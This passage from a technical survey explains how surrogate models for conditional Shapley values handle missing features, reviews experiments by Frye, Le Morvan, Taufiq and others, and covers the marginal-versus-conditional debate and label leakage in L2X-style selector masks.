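With mask bits, the difference in the first layer between "present and zero" and "missing" is the vector $u_i$, which training can set independently of $w_i$. With −1, the difference is $-w_i$, so a missing feature affects the first layer as a very low value of that feature would, and later layers have to correct this. Suppose the right output is 0.1 when a binary feature is 0, 0.9 when it is 1 and 0.5 when it is missing. With zero filling and a mask bit s, the formula 0.5 − 0.4s + 0.8x gives all three. With −1, the output has to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and then rise to 0.9 as the input goes from −1 to 0 to 1, which takes at least one nonlinear unit. A deep network can easily do this for one feature, but has to do it for every feature.

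### Which inputs have ambiguous zeros

Filling with zero works worst for binary features, since zero is one of only two possible values. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026), which models data with systematically missing values, normally gives its network the data with missing values set to zero. For a binary HIV dataset, it also gives the network missingness indicators, because a zero alone could be either a real value or a missing one.

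Zero filling can be safe for a categorical feature. *One-hot encoding* represents a feature with four categories as four bits, exactly one of which is 1. Four zeros match no real category, so they can mark the feature as missing, provided that the subset always includes all four bits or none. The encoding must also keep all four bits. Statistical software often drops one because the other three determine it, and three zeros then denote the dropped category. A 0/1 feature is shortened in the same way, and representing it with two bits makes zero filling unambiguous.

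Analysts usually *standardise* continuous features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then stands for the mean, which a measurement with many decimal places almost never equals exactly. On this scale, −1 is an ordinary value, one standard deviation below the mean, so an analyst who wants an out-of-range code should choose it after scaling. Many quantities, such as the number of hospital visits in the past year, are zero for a large share of people, so without standardisation a zero could be either a real value or a missing one. Standardisation moves the real zeros to a negative number, which leaves zero free to mark missing inputs.

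For images, the effect of zero filling depends on whether it happens before or after image software subtracts an average colour, which it usually does before the image reaches the network. In raw pixel values, 0 is black, so zero filling before the subtraction makes a missing patch identical to a patch of black night sky. A zero written after the subtraction is a uniform mid-tone. A real patch of 16 by 16 pixels would match this only if all 768 of its colour values were exactly zero, which may never happen because raw values are whole numbers and the average colour usually isn't.

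A language model takes a list of *tokens*, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The number 0 is itself an entry in the vocabulary, such as a punctuation mark or padding symbol, so changing a token to 0 replaces it with another token instead of removing it. To mark a token as missing, the zeros should replace its *embedding*, the vector that the network looks up for it. A real token is very unlikely to have an embedding of all zeros.

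### Continuous features and the jump at zero

Josse and colleagues prove that filling gaps with a constant works for continuous features, given enough data. Their theorem assumes that the training data and the new data both have gaps, filled with the same constant. The learning algorithm must be *universally consistent*, meaning that its predictions approach the best possible ones for any data distribution as the data grow. The theorem also requires that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, which holds for a surrogate because training draws subsets at random. Under these conditions, the predictions for incomplete inputs converge to the expected outcome given the visible features, which is the result we want for a surrogate if we replace the outcome with f(x).

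The proof assumes that features have a continuous density, so that a visible value equals the fill value with probability zero. If an input does equal the fill value, the prediction can be wrong. Filling with a constant outside the range of the data avoids this error, and the theorem holds for discrete features if "missing" is an extra category. Josse and colleagues also warn against changing the constant between training and use. For example, predictions may be wrong if an analyst fills the training data with the training mean and later fills new inputs with the mean of the new data.

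Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues prove a more general result in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021). It covers gaps in any number of features, any reason for the gaps, and almost any smooth rule for filling them. Their argument is geometric, and can be illustrated with three continuous features and zero filling. Complete inputs spread through three-dimensional space, inputs with one missing feature lie on one of three planes, inputs with two missing features lie on one of three axes, and the input with no visible features is the origin. Any two of the planes meet only along a line, and an input with one missing feature has zero probability of landing on that line. The missing features of a filled vector can therefore almost always be identified from its position, and a sufficiently flexible model can use a different formula on each plane, each axis and the origin.

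These theorems assume unlimited data, and the function they require can be hard to learn. In the example with x², suppose the fill value is 1/2. The ideal surrogate returns 1/3 at exactly 1/2 and x² everywhere else, so its graph has an infinitely narrow spike one twelfth high. With several features the jumps can be larger. Suppose f is the sum of two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, and the fill value is 0. If $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is missing, the expected value of $x_2$ is 1, so v(S) is 3. If $x_2$ is visible and equals 0.01, the correct output is 2.01. The filled vectors (2, 0) and (2, 0.01) are almost identical, but the outputs should differ by about 1.

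Standard networks are continuous, so they can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope, and visible values close to zero then get outputs partly meant for missing ones. More accurate filling doesn't remove the jumps in general. Le Morvan and colleagues consider data where each gap is filled with the conditional mean of the missing feature. They show that no continuous function is optimal for these data unless the original function is already optimal without retraining, which is true for linear functions but few others.

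Mask bits let the network learn a smoother function, because it doesn't have to treat an exact zero differently from nearby values. In the example with two correlated features, the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ when both are visible and $1.5x_1$ when $x_2$ is missing, and the network can use the mask bit to switch between the two formulas. With an out-of-range code, the network can instead change its output gradually across the gap between the code and the real values, for example between −10 and −3 if the code is −10 and real values rarely fall below −3. However, a code far from the data also produces large numbers in the first layer, which can make training less stable.

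### Experiments with mask bits

In practice, the jumps seem to reduce accuracy less than they could in theory. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated 50 correlated features, deleted half of all values and trained on 100,000 rows with three nonlinear outcome functions. When the gaps were filled with the exact conditional means, an ordinary network came close to the best possible accuracy in every setting, even though no continuous function was optimal. Those means are unknown in real data. The best method that didn't require them was NeuMiss, a network that multiplies its internal values by the missingness indicators at each step of an imputation block and learns to fill the gaps and predict the outcome at the same time.

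Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) report the most relevant test of mask bits in *Imputation for prediction*. They deleted 20 or 50 per cent of the values completely at random from 19 real regression datasets. They then tested every combination of four ways of filling the gaps and three kinds of model, with and without mask bits. The models were a simple neural network, a transformer for tables called SAINT, and the tree ensemble XGBoost. Mask bits generally improved the predictions.

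This is surprising because random deletions contain no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite a proof that, in this situation, the best weight for a mask bit in a linear model is zero. They suspect that mask bits help nonlinear models by acting as a switch for the jumps. To test other explanations, they shuffled the mask bits within each row, which preserves the number of missing values but not their location. The shuffled bits made the neural networks worse and did not affect XGBoost. The benefit therefore depends on knowing which features are missing, and neither the number of missing values nor a general effect of adding noisy inputs explains it. The experiment did not measure jumps, so the switch explanation remains a hypothesis.

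Mask bits also made the accuracy of the filled values matter less. On a bicycle-rental dataset with half the values missing, raising that accuracy by 0.1 (measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions) raised the simple network's R² by 0.023 without mask bits, but not with them. Across the datasets, predictions rarely improved by more than a tenth as much as filling accuracy did, and for XGBoost by about a fortieth or less. An analyst training a surrogate therefore has little reason to build an elaborate imputation model first.

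These models predicted recorded outcomes, and the experiments measured prediction accuracy rather than errors in Shapley values. Each experiment also deleted a fixed share of the values, while a surrogate has to handle any number of visible features, from one to all of them. But surrogate training also deletes values at random, so mask bits should help surrogates too.

### Outputs that drift with the number of missing features

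Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, identify a further problem with zero filling. A missing feature adds nothing to the sums in the first layer, so the sums tend to change as more features become visible. For a network without activation functions or bias terms, they show that the average output over random weights and inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\mu_x\,\mu_m\prod_{i=1}^{L}n_{i-1}\,\mu_w^{i}$$

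where $\mu_x$ is the mean feature value, $\mu_m$ is the share of visible features, $n_{i-1}$ is the number of values entering layer i and $\mu_w^i$ is the mean weight of that layer. Halving the number of visible features halves the average output. For common activation functions such as ReLU, Yi and colleagues prove only a lower bound, which also depends on $\mu_m$.

The drift also appeared in trained networks. For a randomly chosen patient in a hospital dataset, the predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations available to the network, although the dataset showed no such tendency.

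Drift of this kind would distort Shapley values, which compare subsets of different sizes. If every additional visible feature raises the output of g by δ regardless of its value, each Shapley value is too large by δ. With 196 image patches, a drift of 0.001 per patch adds 0.196 to the sum of the attributions. Training partly protects a surrogate, because it covers many subset sizes and any drift increases the loss. Standardising the features should also help, since $\mu_x$ is then zero and the formula no longer depends on $\mu_m$. To check for drift, we can average the output of g over the data for each subset size and see whether the average stays constant.

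Yi and colleagues correct the drift with *sparsity normalisation*. They divide the filled vector by its number of visible features and multiply it by a constant, usually the average number of visible features in the training data. On a dataset of ten million film ratings, this reduced the error of one recommender network from 0.886 to 0.846 rating points. On five disease-prediction tasks, it gave the highest average score among twelve ways of handling missing values, although some margins were very small. The twelve did not include mask bits. On the hospital dataset, it removed the drift but left accuracy about the same.

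Rescaling also removes some of the ambiguity of zero. In the two-feature example, the average number of visible features is 1, so the complete input (1,0) becomes (0.5,0), while (1,0) still means that only $x_1$ is visible. But rescaling doesn't change a vector of zeros, so (0,0) remains ambiguous.

### Learned codes and dropped tokens

A network can also learn its code for missing values during training instead of using one chosen by hand. SAINT, the transformer in Le Morvan and Varoquaux's experiments, converts each numerical feature into a vector and learns a separate vector for each feature when it is missing. As a feature varies, its vector traces a curve through a space with many dimensions, which leaves room for the missing-value vector away from the curve. The two could still coincide, but ambiguity increases the loss, so training favors separating them. Zero filling with mask bits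 does something similar in an ordinary network, where $u_i$ gives each feature its own learned distinction between zero and missing.

A transformer can also run on a shorter list with the missing tokens dropped. This needs no special value to mark missing inputs and reduces computation, but the shorter list can be ambiguous. Dropping "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", a complete sentence with the opposite meaning. The remaining tokens must therefore keep their original position numbers, which show the gap between "was" and "good". Missing words at the end leave no such gap, so the network also needs the length of the original text or a marker for its end.

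| Method | When it is ambiguous | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is also a real value | Jumps at zero; possible drift |
| Zero and mask bits | Never | Twice as many inputs |
| Out-of-range number | The data contain the number after scaling | Missing features resemble extreme values |
| Learned vector | Only if it coincides with a real value's vector | Requires an embedding layer |
| Dropped tokens | Positions or original length are lost | Requires a network that accepts lists of varying length |

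For tables, zero filling with mask bits is the safest default, since it works for every data type and the extra inputs need little computation unless the table has very many features. It may not be the most accurate choice. Le Morvan and Varoquaux point out that it doubles the number of features, and they call for more research on learned vectors and on layers designed for missing values.

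## Frye and colleagues, 2020: a surrogate trained with squared error on four datasets

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye and colleagues compare a subset surrogate with a generative model and with marginal removal. They use four classifiers:

| Dataset | Inputs | Original model | What it predicts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10 yes/no answers about drug use | Random forest | Whether a person has ever taken LSD | 82.2% |
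| Abalone | 8 physical measurements | Neural network | Whether a shellfish is older than the median | 78% |
| Census | 13 personal details | Neural network | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 85% |
| MNIST | 784 black or white pixels | Neural network | Which digit someone wrote | 98% |

The surrogate is an ordinary fully connected network with two hidden layers. It receives −1 in place of every missing input. For each training input, Frye and colleagues draw a subset S with the weights of the Shapley formula, draw a class y at random, and adjust g to reduce

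$$\bigl(f_y(x)-g_y(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

The ideal g returns the conditional expectation of each class probability, by the earlier proof for squared error. Sampling with the Shapley weights never produces the complete input, so an analyst should take v(D) from f instead of g.

Training took between 2,000 and 10,000 passes through the data. Frye and colleagues chose the learning rate and layer width by the error on a validation set. The best width on all four datasets was 512 units, the largest they tried, so a wider network might have done better.

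### The generative alternative

The generative model is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a complete input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns z back into a distribution over inputs. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder, which receives only the visible features, again with −1 in the empty slots, and learns to predict z from them. To complete an input, we draw z from this second encoder and pass it to the decoder:

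$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p(x'\mid z)\,r(z\mid x_S)\,dz$$

Here r is the second encoder's distribution over z, and x′ is a completed input. If the visible pixels could belong to a 7 or a 9, r should give some probability to values of z for both digits, and the decoder should produce some completions of each. The value v(S) is the average output of f over many completions.

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises two KL divergences. The first measures how much the two encoders' distributions of z differ, and the second keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal. The decoder is the weak point because it draws each feature independently once z is fixed. The completions therefore lose any association between features that z doesn't encode, and z had only 2 to 16 dimensions in these experiments.

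### Test errors

Frye and colleagues score all three methods by the surrogate's squared-error loss, measured on test data with Shapley-weighted subsets. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs with the same settings.

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Attainable optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0436 |
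| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | unknown |

Part of each error is unavoidable variance from hiding features. The Drug data has only ten yes/no answers per person, so many people share the same visible ones, and averaging f over the matching people estimates the conditional expectation directly. The error of this average is 0.0436, which we take as the unavoidable part. Subtracting it from the other errors leaves fitting errors of 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for marginal removal. Taking square roots gives typical errors in v(S) of about 2, 10 and 14 percentage points.

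The variance is unknown on the other datasets, but it cancels when we subtract one method's error from another's. Marginal removal therefore differs from the conditional expectation by a root mean square of at least 21 percentage points on Abalone, 10 on Census and 18 on MNIST. The corresponding minimums for the autoencoder are 10, 7 and 12.

The surrogate has an advantage because it is trained to minimise the same squared error that is used as the score. Squared error is still the right score for estimating the conditional expectation. Marginal removal estimates a different quantity, so its high error reflects how much the two definitions differ when features are correlated. The autoencoder does estimate the conditional expectation, but it uses capacity to reproduce features that may hardly affect f, and averaging a finite number of completions adds noise.

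The gaps are too large to come from a lucky training run. Even the smallest, 0.0050 on Census, is about eight times the autoencoder's standard deviation. But all ten runs on each dataset explain the same original model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between models.

An analyst has to weigh the surrogate's roughly tenfold reduction in model evaluations against the computation needed to train it. Comparing twenty models of the same data requires training twenty surrogates but only one autoencoder.

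An explanation can take a lot of computation even with one run of g per subset. For the MNIST explanations, Frye and colleagues drew 16,000 samples per pixel, or about 12.5 million per digit. The pen strokes stand out in the resulting pictures, while marginal removal spreads weaker attributions across the image. They trace the difference to the hybrid images that marginal removal creates. A digit with random pixels from other digits looks like noise to the classifier until nearly all of its own pixels are visible, so only very large subsets contribute much to the marginal attributions. The pictures support this account, but there is no known correct explanation of a digit to compare them with.

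### A check against 1,024 random forests

A surrogate with low test error approximates the conditional expectation, but the conditional expectation may still make a poor explanation. To test whether it makes a good one, Frye and colleagues compared it with a procedure that needs no rule for handling missing features. On the Drug data, they trained a separate random forest on the true labels for each of the $2^{10}$ = 1,024 subsets of features. Each subset's value was its forest's accuracy, so a feature's Shapley value was the average gain in accuracy from adding it.

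They then calculated conditional Shapley values for the probability that the original forest gave to each person's true answer. Averaging these over people gives *global Shapley values*. Their sum is the accuracy the forest would have if it drew its answers at random from its predicted probabilities, minus the accuracy those answers would have if compared with random people's labels.

The global values for the fixed forest agreed with those from the 1,024 retrained forests. We would expect this if the fixed forest is close to optimal, because models trained on labels match the conditional expectation of f only in that case. Tree SHAP, the SHAP software's method for tree ensembles, gave results closer to marginal removal. According to Frye and colleagues, it favours features that trees split on early, which tend to be the most predictive.

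This experiment tests the conditional value function, not the surrogate, because Frye and colleagues obtained the conditional expectations from matching people. They checked the surrogate separately against the same global values and found that it and the autoencoder gave broadly similar results. Both comparisons average over people, so errors for individuals can cancel.

### The case for conditional expectations

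Frye and colleagues use 10,000 synthetic points, each with 20 features, to show how the unrealistic hybrids that marginal removal creates can affect an explanation. In an ordinary point, the features are either all close to 0 or all close to 1. One point in a hundred is an outlier, with its first five features close to one of these values and the other fifteen close to the other. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual points, identified every outlier.

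A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the five deviating features. Marginal removal failed this test for a quarter of outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. The conditional values were wrong far less often. Marginal removal fails because it creates outliers of its own. Replacing some features of a point near 0 with those of a point near 1 produces an outlier even when the original deviating features are hidden. Frye and colleagues calculated both value functions from the known distribution, so the failures come from the definition of marginal removal, not from poor estimation.

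Marginal removal can also make a useful feature look harmful. In another synthetic example, the two features can be read as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment, and the outcome as death. Severe cases get more treatment, so treatment goes together with death, although it slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. Marginal removal gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as intensive treatment of a mild case, and treatment gets a negative global value, which would suggest that it reduces the model's accuracy. One of the shellfish measurements in the Abalone data also got a negative global value with marginal removal. With both the surrogate and the autoencoder, all the global values on Abalone were positive.

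The argument with the most practical weight concerns sensitive features. Suppose that sex is feature $x_1$ and that the other features determine it through some function, $x_1=\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_d)$. We can then replace f by

$$\tilde f(x_2,\dots,x_d)=f\bigl(\Psi(x_2,\dots,x_d),x_2,\dots,x_d\bigr)$$

The new model $\tilde f$ gives the same output as $f$ for every real person but doesn't take sex as an input. Marginal removal gives sex a Shapley value of zero in $\tilde f$, even if it had a large one in $f$. The conditional Shapley values are the same for both models because they depend only on outputs for real data.

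Frye and colleagues tested this on the Census network. They trained it for another 200 passes, adding a penalty for changes in its output when they switched only a person's recorded sex. The altered network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. The marginal global value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. These conditional values came from the autoencoder. Frye and colleagues used the Census surrogate only for the table of errors.

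The experiment shows that a developer can remove sex from the marginal attributions with little effect on the predictions. It is weaker evidence that the altered network still uses sex. If only a few of the original predictions depended on sex, a network that stopped using it would also make the same predictions as the original for most people. The conditional values can't settle this, because they give sex credit in any model whose predictions are associated with it, even if the model doesn't use it.

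### Credit for inputs the model never reads

Critics of conditional attributions object to exactly this behaviour. Take the two binary features from the earlier example, which agree in 80 per cent of cases, but suppose that f depends on $x_1$ alone. It outputs 0.9 when $x_1$ is 1 and 0.1 when $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1,1), the two definitions give:

| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley values |
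|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.28 and 0.12 |
| Marginal removal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.40 and 0 |

Learning that $x_2$ is 1 makes it likely that $x_1$ is 1 too, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.74. Feature 2 therefore gets a conditional Shapley value of 0.12, although f doesn't use it. A better surrogate wouldn't change this, because even a perfect one gives 0.12. As the probability that the two features agree approaches 1, both features' values approach 0.20.

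Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe this as a failure of the *Dummy* axiom, under which a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. Shapley's theorem concerns only v, which does depend on $x_2$, but Sundararajan and Najmi argue that users naturally read the axioms as statements about f. In their fairness example, conditional values may lead an auditor to believe that a model uses a sensitive feature that its developer has removed.

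They also show the effect on real data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model uses three of ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but all seven unused features received non-zero conditional attributions. This may be partly because they estimate the conditional expectation by averaging over patients with matching values, and there are few matches, as described earlier. If every one of a patient's values is unique, all ten features get identical attributions whatever the model does. A surrogate would handle rare values better, but it would still give non-zero attributions to unused features that are correlated with the ones the model uses.

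Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for marginal removal. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A person's real weight and blood pressure may influence each other, but the numbers in the computer don't. Changing the number for weight leaves the number for blood pressure as it was. To find the effect of an input on the output, we should therefore fix that input and let the others vary as they normally do, without conditioning on it:

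$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The *do* notation means that we set the inputs in S to their values instead of observing them. The right-hand side is marginal removal, which keeps the correlations among the missing features and breaks only those between missing and visible ones. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined v(S) as the conditional expectation and used marginal removal as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal removal the correct definition. In their view, a surrogate that estimates the conditional expectation is estimating the wrong quantity, even if it does so more accurately.

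An example from their paper shows where they disagree with Frye and colleagues. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the values 0 and 1 are equally common, and f outputs $x_1$. For the input (1,1), marginal removal gives the features 0.5 and 0, while conditional expectations give them 0.25 each. A second model that outputs $x_2$ agrees with f on every input that can occur. For that model, marginal removal gives the features 0 and 0.5, while the conditional values stay the same.

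Janzing and colleagues hold that the two models' explanations should differ because the models are different functions that respond to different inputs, while Frye and colleagues hold that the explanations should match because the models behave identically on all possible inputs. They disagree about whether a model's outputs on impossible inputs are part of what we want to explain, and the answer can depend on how people use the model. If a sensor breaks and sends 0 for $x_2$ while $x_1$ is 1, the "impossible" input occurs, and the second model is wrong while the first is unaffected. Only marginal removal would have revealed this difference in advance.

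### Choosing by the question

Other researchers see uses for both marginal and conditional values. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values to developers who want to know how the function f works, for instance to debug it. They recommend conditional values for finding out what information a model depends on, including information about a protected group that reaches the model through correlated features.

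Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, illustrate the choice with one model in two settings. In a court, the model predicts whether a convict will reoffend. It uses earlier offences and ignores race, although the two are correlated in the data. The convict should see that the whole prediction comes from the earlier offences. In a hospital, the same formula predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and ignores obesity. Michiels and colleagues think obesity should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

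*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Hugh Chen, Janizek and colleagues, made a similar proposal earlier. It recommends marginal values for a loan applicant who wants to know which features would directly improve the chance of a loan. It recommends conditional values for gene expression in patients with a blood cancer, where they identified more of the true underlying variables. Michiels and colleagues accept the distinction but not the labels in the title, because conditional values depend on the model as well as the data.

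Conditional values measure association, so they can't justify the hospital example's advice to lose weight, which requires knowing a causal effect. If a third factor caused both obesity and a high heart rate, obesity would still get credit even though losing weight wouldn't change the prediction. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but point out that researchers often don't know them. Methods that use causal knowledge need a diagram of which features affect which, and Chen and colleagues say these diagrams are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

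Work continues on both sides. Olsen and Christensen's 2026 method, described in the first section, is meant to estimate conditional values more accurately. *cc-Shapley* (2026), subtitled *Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context*, takes the causal side.

Michiels and colleagues' own solution is to report two numbers for each feature. When feature i joins the visible set S, they first set it to its value but leave the distribution of the remaining hidden features as it was. The change in the average output is the direct part. Then they update that distribution to reflect what feature i reveals about the hidden features, and any further change is the part due to dependence. In the example where f depends on $x_1$ alone, this gives:

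| | Direct part | Part due to dependence | Conditional Shapley value | Marginal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |

The convict can tell from the zero in the direct column that the model doesn't use $x_2$, and from the 0.12 that $x_2$ is still informative about the prediction. The direct parts aren't the same as the marginal Shapley values. If $x_2$ is already visible, setting $x_1$ to 1 only raises the average from 0.74 to 0.9, so $x_1$ loses some of its direct credit to $x_2$. A surrogate doesn't give this split, because it returns only the average output for each subset. With a generative model, we can compute the split by taking its completions for S, overwriting feature i and running f again.

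### A surrogate for a different value function

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise between the two definitions. Blöbaum and Minorics were also co-authors of the causal critique with Janzing. Their value function, *ManifoldShap*, fills in missing features as marginal removal does, but keeps only the hybrids that fall within a region Z of plausible inputs:

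$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]$$

It takes this form when the model's inputs don't affect one another, as Janzing and colleagues assume. Z can be the region where the data are dense enough, or the region that a trained classifier classifies as real data. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values v(S) also differ by at most δ, so a developer can't change the explanation by altering the model outside Z.

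The usual way to calculate v(S) is to average f over the accepted hybrids. As an alternative, Taufiq and colleagues describe a surrogate whose training differs from Frye and colleagues' only in the target:

1. Draw a real input x and a subset S.
2. Replace the missing features with values drawn without regard to the visible ones, and repeat until the hybrid lies in Z.
3. Run f on the hybrid and use the output as the target.
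4. Train g with squared error to predict this target from the visible features.

This works because squared error trains g to predict the mean of its targets for each pattern of visible values, wherever the targets come from. If we accept every hybrid in the second step, g converges to the marginal expectation. Supporters of marginal removal can therefore use a surrogate too, running g once instead of averaging f over a hundred background rows, but f has to run on new hybrids throughout training.

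ManifoldShap can give credit to unused features. In the example where f depends only on $x_1$, suppose that Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1). With $x_2=1$ visible, the only acceptable hybrid is (1,1), so v({2}) is 0.9 and each feature gets 0.20. Conditional expectations give the unused feature less, 0.12. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if Z restricts each feature separately and allows every value the unused feature can take. But when features are strongly correlated, such a region includes many implausible combinations. They describe choosing Z as a trade-off, since a larger region brings the values closer to marginal removal and a smaller one protects better against manipulation.

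They measured this trade-off with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs $x_1$. Conditional expectations ranked the unused $x_2$ first for more than 30 per cent of 500 points, ManifoldShap for 4 per cent and marginal removal for none. They then changed the model to use $x_2$ as well, but only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9 per cent of the data. For this model, marginal removal ranked $x_2$ first for more than half the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10 per cent.

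Taufiq and colleagues also used Frye and colleagues' surrogate to supply conditional values in a test on two real datasets: COMPAS, which describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and a set of crime figures for communities across the United States. The classifier used only a race-related feature for realistic inputs. For unrealistic inputs, it used only two columns that Taufiq and colleagues had invented and made to correlate with that feature. On both datasets, the surrogate's values ranked one of the invented columns first more often than race. Marginal removal had the same problem, because its hybrid inputs were often unrealistic ones for which the classifier used the invented columns. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most inputs and never ranked an invented column first.

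The result confirms that a conditional surrogate can draw attention away from the feature a model uses. The design partly explains this result, since it included two invented columns and only one race feature. If all three received about equal credit, an invented column would rank first two times out of three. Taufiq and colleagues also measured errors against the marginal Shapley values of the unaltered biased classifier, so their measure counted sharing credit among correlated features as an error.

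## REAL-X and EVAL-X: why the training masks must not depend on the input

Frye and colleagues and Taufiq and colleagues train their surrogates on different targets, but both draw the subset S without regard to the input x. Some explanation methods let x determine S. They train a network to choose a short list of important features instead of giving every feature a number.

In L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, a *selector* network receives the complete input and picks k features, with k set by the user. A *predictor* network receives those k values, with zeros elsewhere, and tries to match the output of the model f. Both networks train together on the same cross-entropy loss. After training, one run of the selector gives an explanation, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of runs of f. Covert and colleagues point out that the predictor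 is implicitly a surrogate. They also note that L2X can be interpreted as seeking the features that carry the most information about f's output only if the predictor returns the true class probabilities given the visible features.

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of selected features vary from one input to the next. Their selector pays a penalty λ for each feature it reveals, so the two networks together maximise

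$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim \text{selector}(x)}\bigl[\log g_y(x_S)-\lambda|S|\bigr]$$

where $g_y(x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class y.

### How a mask gives the answer away

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example in which the task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. Joint training can arrive at the following arrangement:

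1. The selector receives the patient's whole record, including the lab results, and works out which diagnosis is more likely.
2. If it is pneumonia, the selector reveals only the patient's height. If it is a cold, it reveals only the hair colour.
3. The predictor receives one value and a missing-value code in every other slot. In training, most patients with a visible height have pneumonia, and most with a visible hair colour have a cold.
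4. The predictor learns to answer "pneumonia" whenever the height slot is filled, whatever the height is.

The two networks now diagnose patients as accurately as a model with the full record, and they are penalized for only one feature. A doctor reading the explanation would conclude that height is a sign of pneumonia.

This comes from the objective itself, not from a failure to optimise it. According to *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022), the L2X objective is a lower bound on the likelihood of the selector and predictor as a single model that imitates f. That likelihood is equally high whether the information reaches the predictor through the visible values or through the choice of slots. The penalty λ even favours the choice of slots, because it can encode the answer with fewer features.

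*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the group behind FastSHAP, proves that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution under such a penalty never selects more than one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the choice of which single pixel to reveal can easily encode one of ten digits. There are 307,721 masks that reveal at most two pixels, and the predictor can store a different set of class probabilities for each, so the mask can also encode the selector's uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, L2X's predictor still identified 96.0 per cent of the digits when L2X was limited to one pixel per image.

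A milder form leaves out only the features that determine which other features matter, which Jethani and colleagues call *control flow features*. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the appropriate image and reveal only that image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so revealing troponin would add a penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best joint solution leaves such features out whenever each branch uses a different set of features.

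### What the predictor learns from dependent masks

The proof for squared error assumed that the subset is drawn without regard to x. To see what happens otherwise, let $\pi_S(x)$ be the probability that the selector chooses S for the input x. Among inputs with the same visible values $x_S$, each now counts in proportion to $\pi_S(x)$, so the best output is a weighted average:

$$g(x_S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_S(X)\,f(X)\mid x_S\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_S(X)\mid x_S\bigr]}=\mu+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\pi_S(X),f(X)\mid x_S\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi_S(X)\mid x_S\bigr]}$$

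Here μ is the conditional expectation that a surrogate should return. If the masks are independent of the input, $\pi_S$ is constant, so the covariance is zero and g converges to μ. If the selector tends to choose S when f is high, g is too high.

The two-feature model from the earlier sections, where f is 0.1 at (0,0) and 0.3 at (0,1), shows the size of the error. Suppose the selector reveals $x_1$ when $x_1$ is 1 and reveals $x_2$ otherwise, and the missing-value code is unambiguous:

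| Visible value | Best output with this selector | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| $x_2=1$ | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| $x_2=0$ | 0.1 | 0.18 |

When $x_2$ is visible, $x_1$ must be 0, so the predictor can determine the complete input and returns f exactly. For $x_2=1$, this changes its output from 0.78 to 0.3.

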